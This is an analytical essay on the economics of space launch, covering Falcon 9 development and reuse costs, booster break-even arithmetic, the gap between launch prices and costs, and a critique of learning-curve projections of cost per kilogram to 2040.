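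SpaceX told NASA that its costs were low because it had a small workforce and less infrastructure, and did most of the work itself. It estimated that each dollar of outsourced work cost $3 to $5 because of subcontractors' overheads and profits. If a traditional contractor outsourced half its work and paid four times as much for it, the whole project would cost 2.5 times as much as doing everything in-house. That would explain a good part of the gap, but the multiplier is SpaceX's own estimate, and NASA acknowledged that it had not analysed the differences in detail.

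### How far the development result generalises

The Falcon 9 result is compatible with the long record of government programmes that cost more than planned. NAFCOM bases its estimates on what past projects finally cost, not on the early estimates of people seeking approval, so they already include the cost of typical problems. They should be roughly right for another project run in the same way, but too high for a company that avoids many of those problems.

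Falcon 9 shows that a different kind of organisation can develop a rocket for a quarter of the modelled cost or less, but a single case can't establish how often that happens. Zapata puts the cost of developing Antares, a rocket built by the company Orbital under the same NASA programme, at $596 million in 2017 dollars, compared with $360 million for Falcon 9. However, Zapata appears to have split Orbital's total evenly between the rocket and its cargo spacecraft. A third company in the programme, Rocketplane Kistler, never got past early funding.

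SpaceHab, a commercial module carried on the Shuttle, was an earlier success story of this kind. In the late 1980s, analysts estimated that NASA could lease the module for $159 million, about 16% of the cost of owning one. Zapata notes that SpaceHab's actual costs later exceeded the original estimates, but that nobody updated the comparison.

SpaceX's own forecasts have not all been as good as its Falcon 9 result. In the same 2011 letter, Shotwell offered to develop a rocket that could carry 150 tonnes to orbit, within five years and for no more than $2.5 billion. She argued that SpaceX had already scaled up tenfold from Falcon 1 to Falcon 9 and could do so again. SpaceX never built that rocket under such a contract, so the offer can't be compared with a result. The nearest equivalent is Starship, on which the company has spent more than $15 billion. Starship is a harder project because SpaceX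 wants to reuse all of it, but its cost is still a reason not to assume that the savings on Falcon 9 will carry over to the next vehicle.

### Predictions about reusable boosters

Low development costs do not make each flight cheap, and experts disagreed about how much reuse would help. One optimistic report, the National Academies' *Reusable Booster System* (2012), found that discarded hardware made up about 70% of the recurring cost of existing American rockets, ranging from 55% for the Titan IV to 85% for the Delta II. It concluded that reusing a booster 50 to 100 times could bring significant savings, citing a model from the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, that estimated savings of perhaps 50% or more.

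The best-known sceptic was Tory Bruno, chief executive of United Launch Alliance (ULA), which built the Atlas V and Delta IV rockets. In April 2016, the week after SpaceX first landed a booster on a ship, Bruno told FlightGlobal that reusing the booster might cut the price of a launch by only 25 to 30%, even if recovery and refurbishment were free. With those costs included, he said, a booster would need about 10 reuses to break even and about 15 to make the effort worthwhile.

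ULA preferred to recover only the engines, which would separate from the booster, descend by parachute and be caught by a helicopter. Bruno expected this to break even after two reuses. Klotz, in *ULA*, describes the choice as one between recovering all of the rocket's value some of the time and two-thirds of it all of the time. In 2016 ULA planned to introduce engine recovery around 2024, but it had not flown the system by August 2025, when NASASpaceflight (2025) reported that experimental flights could start in 2026 or 2027. ULA's schedule was too optimistic, although the company had been too pessimistic about SpaceX's approach.

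SpaceX designed the current version of Falcon 9, Block 5, for at least ten flights per booster without major refurbishment, according to Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal of at* (2026). The most heavily used booster has flown more than three times that many. Ten flights was a minimum, so exceeding it is weaker evidence of pessimism than exceeding a best guess would be.

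### The break-even calculation

The disagreement can be reduced to four quantities. Let s be the booster's share of the cost of an expendable launch, n the number of flights per booster, r the cost of refurbishing a booster as a share of its construction cost, and p the share of payload lost by landing the booster. The cost per kilogram, relative to flying the same rocket expendably, is then

[(1 − s) + s/n + s · r · (n − 1)/n] / (1 − p)

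The first term covers everything except the booster, such as the upper stage and the launch crew. The second spreads the cost of building the booster over its flights. The third adds the cost of refurbishing it before every flight except the first. Dividing by 1 − p accounts for the smaller payload.

For illustration, suppose the booster is 60% of the cost and landing it reduces the payload by 30%. Values below 1 mean reuse saves money.

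| Flights per booster | Refurbishment at 10% of booster cost | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| No limit | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

With refurbishment at 10%, reuse pays by the third flight. At 50% it never pays, however long the booster lasts. Setting the formula equal to 1 gives the break-even number of flights:

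n = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) − p]

Reuse can pay only if s(1 − r), the most that reuse can save on the booster, is larger than p.

More than one set of assumptions gives ULA's break-even point of about ten flights. With the same booster share and payload loss, refurbishment would have to cost about 44% of a new booster. Refurbishment could also cost only 10% if the booster is 30% of the launch cost and the payload loss is 24%. Bruno's remark that free reuse would save at most 25 to 30% fits the second set better. ULA may therefore have been wrong mainly about the booster's share of a Falcon 9's cost, rather than how hard the booster would be to refurbish.

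The payload loss matters only when the customer needs the lost capacity. If a satellite is light enough to fly on a rocket that lands its booster, p is effectively zero for that launch, and reuse saves money on the second flight as long as refurbishing the booster costs less than building a new one. The loss does matter on Starlink launches, because SpaceX can fill the rocket with satellites.

The number of flights also depends on how reliably boosters return. If a company recovers its boosters on a fraction q of flights and never retires one, each booster makes an average of 1/(1 − q) flights. A recovery rate of 50% gives an average of two flights, and 90% gives ten. In April 2016 SpaceX had landed two boosters and reflown none, so it was reasonable to doubt that the company would reach 90%.

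### How often boosters have flown

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, says that it had reflown one booster 34 times by the end of March 2026. That count is probably one too high, because Pearlman (2026), in *Watch SpaceX set new rocket reuse record with 35th launch*, reported the record booster's 35th launch on 8 June. The booster could therefore have made at most 34 flights by the end of March, of which 33 were reflights. It made its 37th flight in August, and Mogg (2026), in *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected*, still gave 37 as the record in October.

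The average number of flights per booster matters more than the record, because SpaceX also has to pay for every booster it loses or discards early. In early 2020, by Aviation Week's count, SpaceX had flown 14 Block 5 boosters on 31 missions. Two of those missions used the Falcon Heavy, which has three boosters, so the average was 2.5 flights per booster, still far from ULA's break-even point. Teslarati's *SpaceX competitor ULA CEO still questions the economic value of reusable rockets* reported that Bruno remained unconvinced after SpaceX had begun to refly boosters.

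By March 2026 SpaceX had made about 650 launches, more than 540 of them with used boosters. The other 110 or so used new boosters, which works out to an average of about six launches per booster. Excluding the roughly three dozen launches before SpaceX first reflew a booster in 2017 raises the average to about eight. This rough average understates current performance because it includes early boosters that SpaceX discarded after one or two flights and recent ones that will fly again. It still shows that the typical booster has flown far less often than the record holder.

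### What launches cost SpaceX

SpaceX does not publish the marginal cost of a Falcon 9 launch or the cost of refurbishing a booster. Its executives have said little that outsiders could check. Shotwell said only "We save a lot of money" when Aviation Week asked how much reuse had reduced costs.

SpaceX's financial statements are more informative. The direct costs of its launch business (its "cost of revenue") fell from $1.541 billion in 2024 to $1.352 billion in 2025. These figures exclude Starlink launches, whose costs SpaceX counts as part of the satellites. SpaceX flew 45 launches for outside customers in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so the direct cost per outside launch fell from about $34 million to about $31 million.

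An ordinary Falcon 9 launch probably costs less than that, because the total also covers Dragon missions and development work for the government. But the total excludes $349 million in selling and administrative costs, which would raise the 2025 average to about $40 million.

SpaceX attributes most of the decrease to reuse, which lowered depreciation by $240 million. Depreciation is the part of a booster's construction cost charged to each flight, and SpaceX spreads the cost of flight hardware over 5 to 25 flights. The company also says assuming five more or five fewer remaining flights would not have materially changed its 2025 operating income. The formula predicts this for a mature fleet, in which construction is already a small part of the cost of each flight.

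The accounts also show that SpaceX wrote off about $24 million in early 2025, mainly for one Falcon 9 booster damaged after landing. A write-off covers only the cost that the company has not yet depreciated, so the booster probably cost at least that much to build.

An outside estimate of $30 million per booster is therefore plausible. At that price, new boosters for all 165 launches in 2025 would have cost almost $5 billion. SpaceX had spent $1.7 billion on its entire stock of reusable flight hardware, including boosters, engines, nose cones and Dragon capsules. Reuse has clearly spared SpaceX a great deal of construction, whatever refurbishment costs.

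The $30 million estimate comes from a model by the researcher Brian Basson, which donmcgee (2026), in *Financial Modeling Validates SpaceX Falcon 9 Booster Economics and Margins*, describes. Basson assumes that refurbishment costs $300,000 per flight and that each booster flies 25 times:

| Item | Cost per launch |
|---|---|
| Booster, including refurbishment | $1.5 million |
| New upper stage | $8.0 million |
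| Nose cone | $1.0 million |
| Propellant | $0.25 million |
| Ground, launch-range and recovery operations | $3.0 million |
| Total | $13.7 million |

Correct arithmetic does not show that the inputs are accurate, though the article treats it as validating the model. The refurbishment figure is the least certain. If it were ten times as high, at $3 million, the total would rise only to about $16.3 million, and reuse would still easily save money. Live in the Future, a blog critical of SpaceX's valuation, cites two other outside estimates of marginal cost, $15 million and $28 million. SpaceX has not disclosed the actual number, so all of these are guesses, but none suggests that reuse loses money.

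The average of $31 million to $40 million is higher than these marginal estimates because it includes fixed costs and more expensive missions.

### Which of the critics' assumptions failed

ULA's break-even figure was too high for Falcon 9, at least by the mid-2020s. SpaceX learned to recover boosters reliably, and its falling depreciation suggests that a booster pays for itself well before the end of its life. The evidence on refurbishment is less direct, because the filing mentions declining refurbishment costs as one reason for expecting more flights from each booster but gives no amounts.

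The critics' assumption about demand was more reasonable. In 2015 and 2016, neither ULA nor SpaceX launched more than about a dozen rockets a year. Reuse saves less at such rates because a company must keep its booster factory open even if it needs only one new booster a year.

Suppose a factory costs $200 million a year to run, plus $15 million for each booster, and the rest of a launch costs $20 million. At ten launches a year with a new booster each time, the boosters cost $35 million per launch and the whole launch costs $55 million. If each booster flies ten times, the company builds one a year for $215 million, or $21.5 million per launch. The cost of a launch falls by only about 25%, to $41.5 million, although the company builds 90% fewer boosters. If landing the booster also reduces the payload by 30%, the cost per kilogram is about 8% higher than with a new booster each time, even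 if refurbishment is free.

Under the same assumptions, launching on reused boosters costs less per kilogram than launching on new ones only if the company launches more than 20 times a year. At 165 launches a year, reuse is about 10% cheaper. A sceptic in 2016 who expected a dozen launches a year could therefore have understood the engineering and still concluded that reuse would not save money.

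SpaceX reached its high flight rate mostly by launching its own satellites. In the second quarter of 2026, only 10 of its 38 launches were for outside customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Even without Starlink, the 43 outside launches of 2025 would have been enough in this example for reuse to make the cost per kilogram about 6% lower than with new boosters.

The critics were also right that reuse reduces the work at a rocket factory. In 2025 SpaceX increased its provision for surplus and obsolete parts by $51 million, mainly because reuse had reduced demand for them. The increase was about a fifth of what SpaceX saved on depreciation that year.

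## What customers paid for launches

Reusing boosters made Falcon 9 launches cheaper for SpaceX, but the company did not have to pass the saving on to customers. Price records can show whether it did. They also avoid some of the guesswork in cost estimates, which depend partly on how many flights an analyst spreads a booster's cost over.

Most launch contracts are private, so researchers often use advertised prices instead of what customers paid. SpaceNews points out that SpaceX publishes its prices but charges different customers different amounts, and that NASA has not always disclosed what it pays.

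A price can also be far below cost. The cheapest launch in Futron's *Space Transportation Costs* (2002), at $465 per kilogram, was on the Shtil, a converted Russian missile. The Russian Navy paid part of the cost because the launches doubled as missile exercises.

### Falling prices in the 1990s

Futron, an American consulting firm, calculated price per pound in two ways. In the simpler one, it divided a rocket's typical price by its maximum payload. In the other, it divided the price of each launch by the mass actually carried, using the rocket's average price when the contract price was unknown.

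By the second measure, the average price of launching a commercial satellite to geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, fell 35% between 1990 and 2000, from $18,158 to $11,729 per pound in 2000 dollars (about $40,000 to $26,000 per kilogram). That averages 4.3% a year, but nearly all of the drop came in the first half of the decade.

Futron attributed much of the one-third fall in prices to competition. China's Long March and Russia's Proton entered the commercial market at low prices, helped by cheaper labour and infrastructure, and by the end of the decade Western companies charged roughly the same per pound. The fall in prices therefore may not mean that engineers had reduced the cost of launches.

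Futron found no clear trend for lower orbits. Most launches after 1995 cost around $10,000 per pound, at least double what one would expect from the list prices and capacities of medium-sized and large rockets, mainly because these payloads used less than half of the rocket's capacity on average. Geosynchronous launches used 80 to 90%.

The study stops at 2000 because public information on prices then largely dried up.

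### The fall from $18,500 to $2,700 per kilogram

The Center for Strategic and International Studies dataset covers a longer period. Roberts (2022) reports in *Space Launch to Low Earth Orbit* that newer vehicles tend to be cheaper per kilogram after adjusting for inflation. The adjusted figures fell gradually from 1957 to 2005 and more steeply from 2005 to 2020, although the unadjusted figures rose until 2005.

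This dataset mixes prices with costs, although it is often read as a price history. Roberts typically used unit flyaway cost, and the figures for some older vehicles also include development costs. Each vehicle has a single figure, so the data cannot show later price increases.

The often-quoted fall from $18,500 to $2,700 per kilogram comes from Jones's 2018 paper. The $18,500 figure is an average for 22 vehicles that first flew between 1970 and 2000. Counting every vehicle in Jones's table equally, however often it flew, gives an average of about $18,600. For the Space Shuttle, Jones used a programme cost of $1.7 billion per flight, whereas Futron had used $300 million. The Shuttle alone raises the average by about $2,000.

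Small rockets also raise the average because they cost more per kilogram. Without the Shuttle and six small rockets, the average is about $13,900 per kilogram, and Falcon 9's price is about a fifth of the earlier average instead of a seventh.

According to Teslarati, the $62 million list price was for a flight that recovers the booster. The $2,700 figure divides that price by the payload of a flight that discards it. If recovery reduces the payload by 30%, as in the earlier example, the price rises to about $3,900 per kilogram. That is still less than a third of the $13,100 Jones gives for the European Ariane 5, a leading competitor.

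The date is also wrong in some retellings. SpaceX's 2026 prospectus gives $2,700 per kilogram as the cost of the first version of Falcon 9, in 2010. Jones plotted the figure at 2010 but took the price and payload from SpaceX's website in 2018. The 2010 version could carry only about 10 tonnes, so at the 2011 price of $54 million it cost over $5,000 per kilogram. The cost per kilogram later fell because the rocket became more powerful, even though the price of a launch rose.

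### What NASA paid

Moon Kim, an analyst at NASA, used the agency's internal spending records instead of advertised prices. *Counting Stars and Costs* (Kim, 2024) distinguishes between the initial saving when commercial launches replaced the Shuttle, which earlier studies had confirmed, and the continuing fall in prices that competition should bring. Kim tested for the continuing fall and published the results in *Acta Astronautica* in 2025.

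The sample, according to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions*, was 88 uncrewed missions launched from 1996 to 2024. Kim adjusted NASA's spending on each launch for inflation, divided it by the mass launched, and used a regression to allow for differences between missions. NASA paid an average of $152,000 per kilogram, and the amount rose by 2.82% a year. Over 28 years this compounds to

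1.0282^28 ≈ 2.18

so the inflation-adjusted price per kilogram more than doubled.

A second regression allowed the trend to change after a new launch company, evidently SpaceX, entered in 2016, but it showed no statistically significant change. The totals include some of NASA's own costs, such as integrating the spacecraft with the rocket, but these do not explain the increase. Payments to the launch companies alone rose faster, at 4% a year, a rate that would triple them in 28 years.

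Kim's main explanation is that NASA has few sellers to choose from and cannot easily wait for a better offer. Only four American companies were selling launches in 2024, and NASA's schedule depends on its scientific goals. A company that knows this can keep its savings as profit. Kim also acknowledges that the companies' costs may have risen, which cannot be ruled out from NASA's records alone.

The sample is small, at about three missions a year, and only nine of its 29 years are after SpaceX's entry. A moderate change in trend could easily have gone undetected.

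Price per kilogram can also rise because payloads get lighter. NASA paid about $50.3 million to launch IXPE, a small X-ray telescope, on a Falcon 9. That total included other mission costs and was still less than SpaceX's list price at the time. But IXPE weighed about 350 kg, so NASA paid about $144,000 per kilogram, close to the average in Kim's sample. A regression can correct for such differences only if it includes the right features of each mission.

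NASA's science missions also often need safety checks and custom work beyond a standard launch. If those requirements grew over time, part of the price increase paid for a better service. The price of cargo flights to the International Space Station, which are routine and carry standardised payloads, fell by 1.9% a year from 2012 to 2022, according to Space Insider, or about 17% in total.

The US military paid a premium as well. Teslarati reported that SpaceX's first launch of a new GPS navigation satellite was priced at $83 million and the next three at about $97 million each, compared with a base price of $62 million. Some of the difference paid for extra performance and assurance, since the first of these launches used up the whole rocket.

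Kim's study therefore gives good reason to doubt that NASA's science missions benefited much from Falcon 9's falling costs. It provides little evidence about other customers, and it cannot show what NASA would have paid if SpaceX had never entered the market.

### SpaceX's promises and list prices

Falcon 1 made only five flights before SpaceX retired it in 2009, so Falcon 9 offers a much better record. When SpaceX announced Falcon 9 in 2005, it quoted $27 million, or $35 million with the larger nose cone that became standard. By 2011 the price was $54 million. SpaceX's forecast was too optimistic, since $35 million adjusted for inflation is about $40 million in 2011 dollars, or roughly 0.75 times the actual price.

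New Space Economy gives the later list prices. The last column adjusts them roughly, using US consumer prices.

| Year | Falcon 9 list price | In early 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $54 million | $78 million |
| 2018 | $62 million | $80 million |
| 2022 | $67 million | $76 million |
| 2026 | $74 million | $74 million |

Falcon 9's nominal list price rose by 37% from 2011 to 2026 and by 19% from 2018 to 2026. After adjusting for inflation, it fell by about 5% and 8% over those periods. Falcon 9 was already much cheaper than its Western competitors in 2018, when Jones wrote that SpaceX had reused the rocket only a few times and that the projected savings were still to come. Most of SpaceX's experience with reusing Falcon 9 came after that. Customers benefited from SpaceX's cheaper way of building rockets, but very little of the later saving from reuse shows up in the list price.

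Falcon Heavy's price record is less clear. Jones recorded a list price of $90 million in 2018, or about $1,400 per kilogram at the full payload of 63,800 kg. The newsletter longyield puts the highest 2026 list prices at $150 million or more, which would be at least $2,350 per kilogram at that payload. The two prices may cover different services, because a Falcon Heavy that recovers its boosters cannot carry the full payload.

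Shared launches became more expensive per kilogram. SpaceX began selling them in 2019 and soon settled on $1 million for up to 200 kg, or $5,000 per kilogram. The 2026 rate of $7,000 per kilogram is 40% higher, or about 10% higher after inflation. However, SpaceX also reduced the minimum purchase, so customers with very small satellites now pay less. The price of launching a 50 kg satellite fell from $1 million in 2019 to $350,000 in 2026.

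### Revenue per paying launch

SpaceX's accounts allow a rough estimate of what customers pay per launch. Its launch business had revenue of $4.086 billion in 2025. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, counts 43 Falcon launches for outside customers that year, so revenue per paying launch was about $95 million, or $97 million using longyield's count of 42. Most of the 170 launches in SpaceX's own table carried its own satellites, so dividing by all of them would give a misleadingly low $24 million.

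The $95 million is 28% above Falcon 9's list price, but it is not the average price of a Falcon 9 launch. The revenue also covers Falcon Heavy launches, Dragon flights carrying crew and cargo, and work on Starship. Most of it comes from government contracts, which often include extra services. Customers do not always pay in the year of the launch, and a flight shared by several customers counts as one launch.

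By chartingtherubicon's figures, these launches carried 312 tonnes in total, so the same revenue comes to about $13,100 per kilogram. That is four times the $3,250 per kilogram that the 2026 list price implies for a full rocket, partly because of the extra services and partly because outside customers rarely fill the rocket.

Sacra puts revenue growth at 8% in 2025, which implies revenue of about $3.8 billion in 2024, or $84 million for each of that year's 45 outside launches. Revenue per paying launch therefore rose by about 13% in 2025, while direct cost per launch fell by about 8%. SpaceX links the revenue growth to additional cargo missions for NASA and a military contract, so the rise per launch may reflect more expensive missions rather than higher prices for the same ones. Either way, there is no sign that customers received most of the saving.

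Revenue exceeded direct costs by about $2.7 billion in 2025, but SpaceX spent $3.0 billion on research and development for Starship, which outside customers were in effect helping to pay for.

### Why prices can stay high when costs fall

In a highly competitive market, a company that charged well above its costs would lose customers to a cheaper rival. A company with few rivals can keep its price just low enough to win the contract. SpaceX needs to beat the other rockets available to a customer, and its costs only set the lowest price it would accept.

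A standard economic model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a single seller faces demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at a price m. If each launch costs c, the most profitable price is

P = (m + c) / 2

so the customer gets only half of any cost reduction. With m at $120 million and c at $40 million, the price is $80 million. Halving the cost to $20 million lowers the price to $70 million, a cut of only 12.5%. A forecaster who predicted the new cost exactly but assumed that the price would halve too would expect $40 million, for a score of 0.57.

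The formula is only an illustration, because SpaceX has competitors. But cutting prices is unattractive whenever lower prices bring in few extra customers. After a 35% cut, a company needs about 54% more sales to keep the same revenue. Futron noted that the price reductions of the 1990s did not bring more business. Commercial launches fell from over 35 a year in the late 1990s to 16 in 2001.

A forecast that blurs cost and price can look much better or worse depending on which of the two it is compared with. The day after SpaceX first landed a booster, in December 2015, Fortune (2015) suggested that reuse could cut the average cost of a launch from $60–70 million to $6–8 million (about $8–11 million in 2026 dollars) "in the foreseeable future". That forecast is 0.3 to 0.8 times the outside estimates of Falcon 9's marginal cost, which run from $13.7 million to $28 million, but only 0.11 to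 0.15 times the 2026 list price.

Fortune predicted that the lower figure would open space to research institutions, companies and governments, so its forecast was about prices as well as costs. The forecast was too optimistic about both, but much more so about prices.

The same caution applies to the 96% fall in average launch cost since 1960 that Terzi and Nicoli estimate. In their study's abstract, on the Bennett School website (2026), they warn that monopolistic behaviour in the launch market could limit future gains. A company that launches its own satellites can benefit from lower costs immediately. SpaceX pays only its own costs to launch a Starlink satellite, while a competitor that buys a Falcon 9 flight also pays SpaceX's margin.

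## Statistical learning curves for launch

SpaceX's prices depend on its competitors as well as its costs, so price records cannot show whether rockets themselves are getting cheaper. In a July 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Terzi and Nicoli estimated launch costs over 65 years and fitted learning curves to them. They project an average cost of about $300 per kilogram in 2040. Their model is published, so readers can check the assumptions behind this figure.

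### How the study measures cost

The dataset covers 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025, by more than 330 rocket configurations. For each configuration, Terzi and Nicoli looked up the unit flyaway cost, which leaves out development, and converted it to 2024 dollars. Where they found no figure, they sometimes used the cost of the closest rocket in the same family. They measured volume by the largest payload each rocket could have carried to low Earth orbit, even if it flew half empty or went higher.

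By this method, the average launch cost fell from $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025. Earlier studies "considered the cost of the rockets, but not how much they launched", Nicoli told Choi (2026) in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*. A cheap rocket that rarely flies has little effect on the new average.

The dataset is incomplete. *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* counts 5,510 launches worldwide between 1957 and 2015 alone. Most of the missing launches are probably Soviet, since an earlier version of the analysis, *Space Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2024), left out the Soviet Union because of poor data. Some Soviet rockets were cheap, so the true average cost during the Cold War may have been lower than the dataset shows, and the fall since then smaller.

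The 2025 average may also be too low. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* puts the payload launched that year at about 4,900 tonnes, and Terzi and Nicoli put SpaceX's share at roughly 75%, or about 3,700 tonnes. Across 165 Falcon launches, that is 22 tonnes each, close to the 22.8 tonnes a Falcon 9 can carry if it discards its booster, which SpaceX rarely does. If landing the booster cuts the payload by 30%, as in the earlier examples, the average for 2025 was closer to $5,000 per kilogram.

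### Five learning rates

Terzi and Nicoli report several learning rates, which measure different things:

| What the rate describes | Period | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative payload |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 1960–2025 | 21.2% |
| Industry average | Cold War | 17% |
| Industry average | After the Cold War | 44% |
| Cost within a rocket family | Whole period | About 6% |
| Cost within a rocket family | After the Cold War | About 8% |

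The industry averages are experience curves. To estimate the learning curves within families, Terzi and Nicoli compared each family's costs with that family's own average. In some versions, they also removed changes that affected every family in the same year.

If launch cost falls 44% with each doubling of cumulative payload, it halves after 1.2 doublings. If it falls 21.2% per doubling, halving takes 2.9 doublings. At 8%, halving takes 8.3 doublings, which means cumulative payload must grow to about 320 times its original level.

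But the learning rates within rocket families may be too low. The dataset takes its costs from sources on each configuration, and if a source gives only one figure, every launch of that configuration has the same cost, so learning appears only when the maker introduces a new version. Cumulative payload accounts for less than half of the variation in cost within families, compared with 79% of the variation in the industry average.

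The rate for the whole period is close to the Cold War rate, even though costs have since fallen much faster, because most of the doublings happened early, when the running total was small. At 21.2% per doubling, a fall from $87,023 to $3,868 takes about 13 doublings. Terzi and Nicoli (2024) put cumulative payload, excluding the Soviet Union, at 21,884 tonnes in 2015 and 31,183 tonnes in 2023. Adding two more years brings the total to about 40,000 tonnes in 2025, and working back from 2015 at 700 tonnes a year gives about 18,000 tonnes in 2010. By this rough count, cumulative payload has doubled only a little more than once since 2010.

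Wright's law fits the industry average well, especially from 2000, when cumulative payload accounts for 95% of the variation in cost. But a steady percentage fall each year fits almost as well, at 91%. When production grows at a fairly constant rate, both rules predict nearly the same fall in cost, so it is hard to tell from the data which rule is right. Their forecasts differ if production speeds up or slows down. Over the whole period, the fitted trend is a fall in cost of 2.9% a year. If that continued from 2025, cost would be about $2,500 per kilogram in 2040.

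Terzi and Nicoli's tests could not rule out that average cost follows a random walk, in which each year's change adds to the last and nothing pulls the series back to a trend. A random walk can appear to fit a smoothly rising series closely even if the two have no stable relationship. They argue that this is not a concern because cumulative payload stays close to a trend, but cost could still follow a random walk. They got similar results from models that allow one year's error to carry over into the next, which is somewhat reassuring. With only 66 annual averages, the tests have little power to distinguish a random walk from a series that returns to a trend.

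Experience can make rockets cheaper, but cheaper rockets can also attract more payload. SpaceX could afford to launch thousands of Starlink satellites partly because Falcon 9 was already cheap. The fitted curve combines both effects, so launching more payload on an existing rocket might lower its cost by less than the curve suggests.

Terzi and Nicoli also compare launch with other technologies. Solar modules became 20.2% cheaper per doubling between 1975 and 2019, and transatlantic freight became 15.5% cheaper per doubling after the arrival of steamships. Launch has the steeper curve, but solar modules became cheaper faster. Their price fell by 99.8% from 1975 to 2023, while the cost of launch fell by 85.3%. (One sentence in the article states that launch improved faster over time, but these figures and the methods section show the opposite.) Solar's curve has also held over far more growth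 in production, which makes it safer to extrapolate.

### The plateau after Apollo and the break in 2010

Launch costs fell quickly in the 1960s, to roughly $20,000 per kilogram by the early 1970s. The average then rose slightly and stayed about level until the early 1990s, partly because NASA stopped flying the Saturn V. *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* reports that the Saturn V could launch payload for $6,300 per kilogram in 2015 dollars, so its retirement raised the average even if no other rocket became more expensive.

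Under Wright's law, cost should have kept falling, because the 1970s had more launches than any other decade up to 2015. A forecast based on 1960s data would have been too optimistic for about twenty years, as the experts of the early 1970s were.

Terzi and Nicoli blame the plateau on Cold War governments, which used their national rockets regardless of cost. Commercial customers later cared more about price. This explanation is plausible, but missing Soviet data could exaggerate the later fall in average cost. If the dataset includes Russian launches after 1991 but few Soviet ones before, cheap rockets that had been flying for years would enter the average only in the 1990s, lowering it even if nobody's costs had fallen.

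To find out whether the rate of improvement had changed, the authors looked for the year in which splitting the curve in two would most improve the fit. That year was 2010, when Falcon 9 first flew, and they connect the break with the rocket and its partial reuse. But SpaceX did not refly a booster until 2017, so reuse cannot explain the first years after the break. Falcon 9's low manufacturing cost is a better explanation for those years. The test cannot show how long the faster rate will last.

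### Cheaper rockets or a shift between rockets

Terzi and Nicoli used a method called a Bennett decomposition to separate savings on individual rockets from the effect of moving payload to cheaper ones:

change in average cost = Σ (mean share × change in cost) + Σ (mean cost × change in share)

The sums run over rocket families. A family's share is its part of the total payload, and each mean is the average of the values at the start and end of the period.

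Suppose rocket A's cost rises from $20,000 to $22,000 per kilogram and rocket B's from $8,000 to $9,000, while A's share of the payload drops from 80% to 30%. The average cost per kilogram falls by $4,700, from $17,600 to $12,900. The first sum is +$1,550, because both rockets became more expensive. The second is −$6,250, because half of the payload moved from A to the cheaper B.

In the real data before 1995, as in this example, the whole fall in the average came from the second sum, the shift to cheaper rockets. Governments were trying out many designs and flew most of them too few times to learn much. Since 1995, learning and the shift to cheaper rockets have both lowered the average, and the shift has contributed more.

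The result depends on how the authors define a family. They grouped rockets by design rather than by manufacturer, so savings from Falcon 9's upgrades and the introduction of reuse count as savings within a family. A move from Falcon 9 to Starship would count as a shift between families, even if SpaceX's experience with Falcon 9 made Starship possible. The 8% rate therefore doesn't measure everything a company can learn.

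One company already launches most of the payload, which limits how much further such a shift can go. If Falcon 9 costs $3,000 per kilogram and carries 75% of the total, all other rockets must cost about $6,500 per kilogram on average to produce the 2025 figure of $3,868. Moving every remaining payload to Falcon 9 would then lower the average by only 22%, so another large drop in the average would require a much cheaper rocket.

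Starship could be that rocket, and Terzi and Nicoli acknowledge that future savings depend heavily on it. This dependence gives the forecast less statistical support than the long record of launches suggests. An unusually cheap rocket may turn up fairly regularly when many designs compete, but with one main candidate, the outcome depends on whether that project works and how soon.

Countries that want their own access to space will also keep using expensive national rockets, so the authors expect geopolitical tension to slow the fall in the average cost per kilogram. If a tenth of the payload in 2040 flew on rockets costing $3,000 per kilogram, the average would be at least $300, even if every other launch were free.

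### The projection of $300 per kilogram

In their central scenario, Terzi and Nicoli assume that payload grows by 13.3% a year, its average rate from 2010 to 2025. The article does not make clear whether this rate applies to the payload launched each year or to the running total. The University of Cambridge gives figures of 4,900 tonnes in 2025, 9,100 in 2030 and 32,000 in 2040, which match 13.3% growth in the payload launched each year.

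It makes little difference whether the 13.3% growth rate applies to annual payloads or to the running total. Annual payloads from 2026 to 2040 add up to about 230,000 tonnes. Adding these to the 40,000 tonnes launched by 2025 makes the running total almost seven times as large, or about 2.7 doublings. If the running total itself grew by 13.3% a year, it would also double 2.7 times.

The table shows the cost at different learning rates, starting from $3,868 and assuming 0.9 doublings by 2030 and 2.7 by 2040.

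| Fall per doubling | Cost per kilogram in 2030 | Cost per kilogram in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (within families since the Cold War) | $3,600 | $3,100 |
| 21.2% (industry, whole period) | $3,100 | $2,000 |
| 44% (industry since the Cold War) | $2,300 | $800 |
| 62% | $1,600 | $280 |
| Published projection | $1,569 | $273 |

The study's best-known rate, 21.2%, leads to a cost about seven times the published projection. To reach $273, cost has to fall by about 62% per doubling. According to the methods section, the projection uses the steeper slope estimated for the years since 2010, so the difference is not an arithmetical error. But news coverage that puts the 21.2% rate next to the $300 forecast gives the impression that the forecast is based on that rate.

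The evidence for the steep slope is much weaker than the 65-year record. The slope comes from 16 annual averages, and cumulative payload doubled only about once in that time. The projection extends it over almost three more doublings. Falcon 9 also replaced expensive rockets during those 16 years, which was a one-off change.

If the cost per kilogram fell by more than 50% per doubling, the industry's total costs would fall even as capacity grew. At $3,868 per kilogram, 4,900 tonnes of capacity cost about $19 billion in 2025. At $273 per kilogram, the 32,000 tonnes projected for 2040, about six and a half times as much, would cost about $9 billion. This could happen if a fully reusable rocket took over nearly all launches, but it would require a change of technology on top of ordinary learning.

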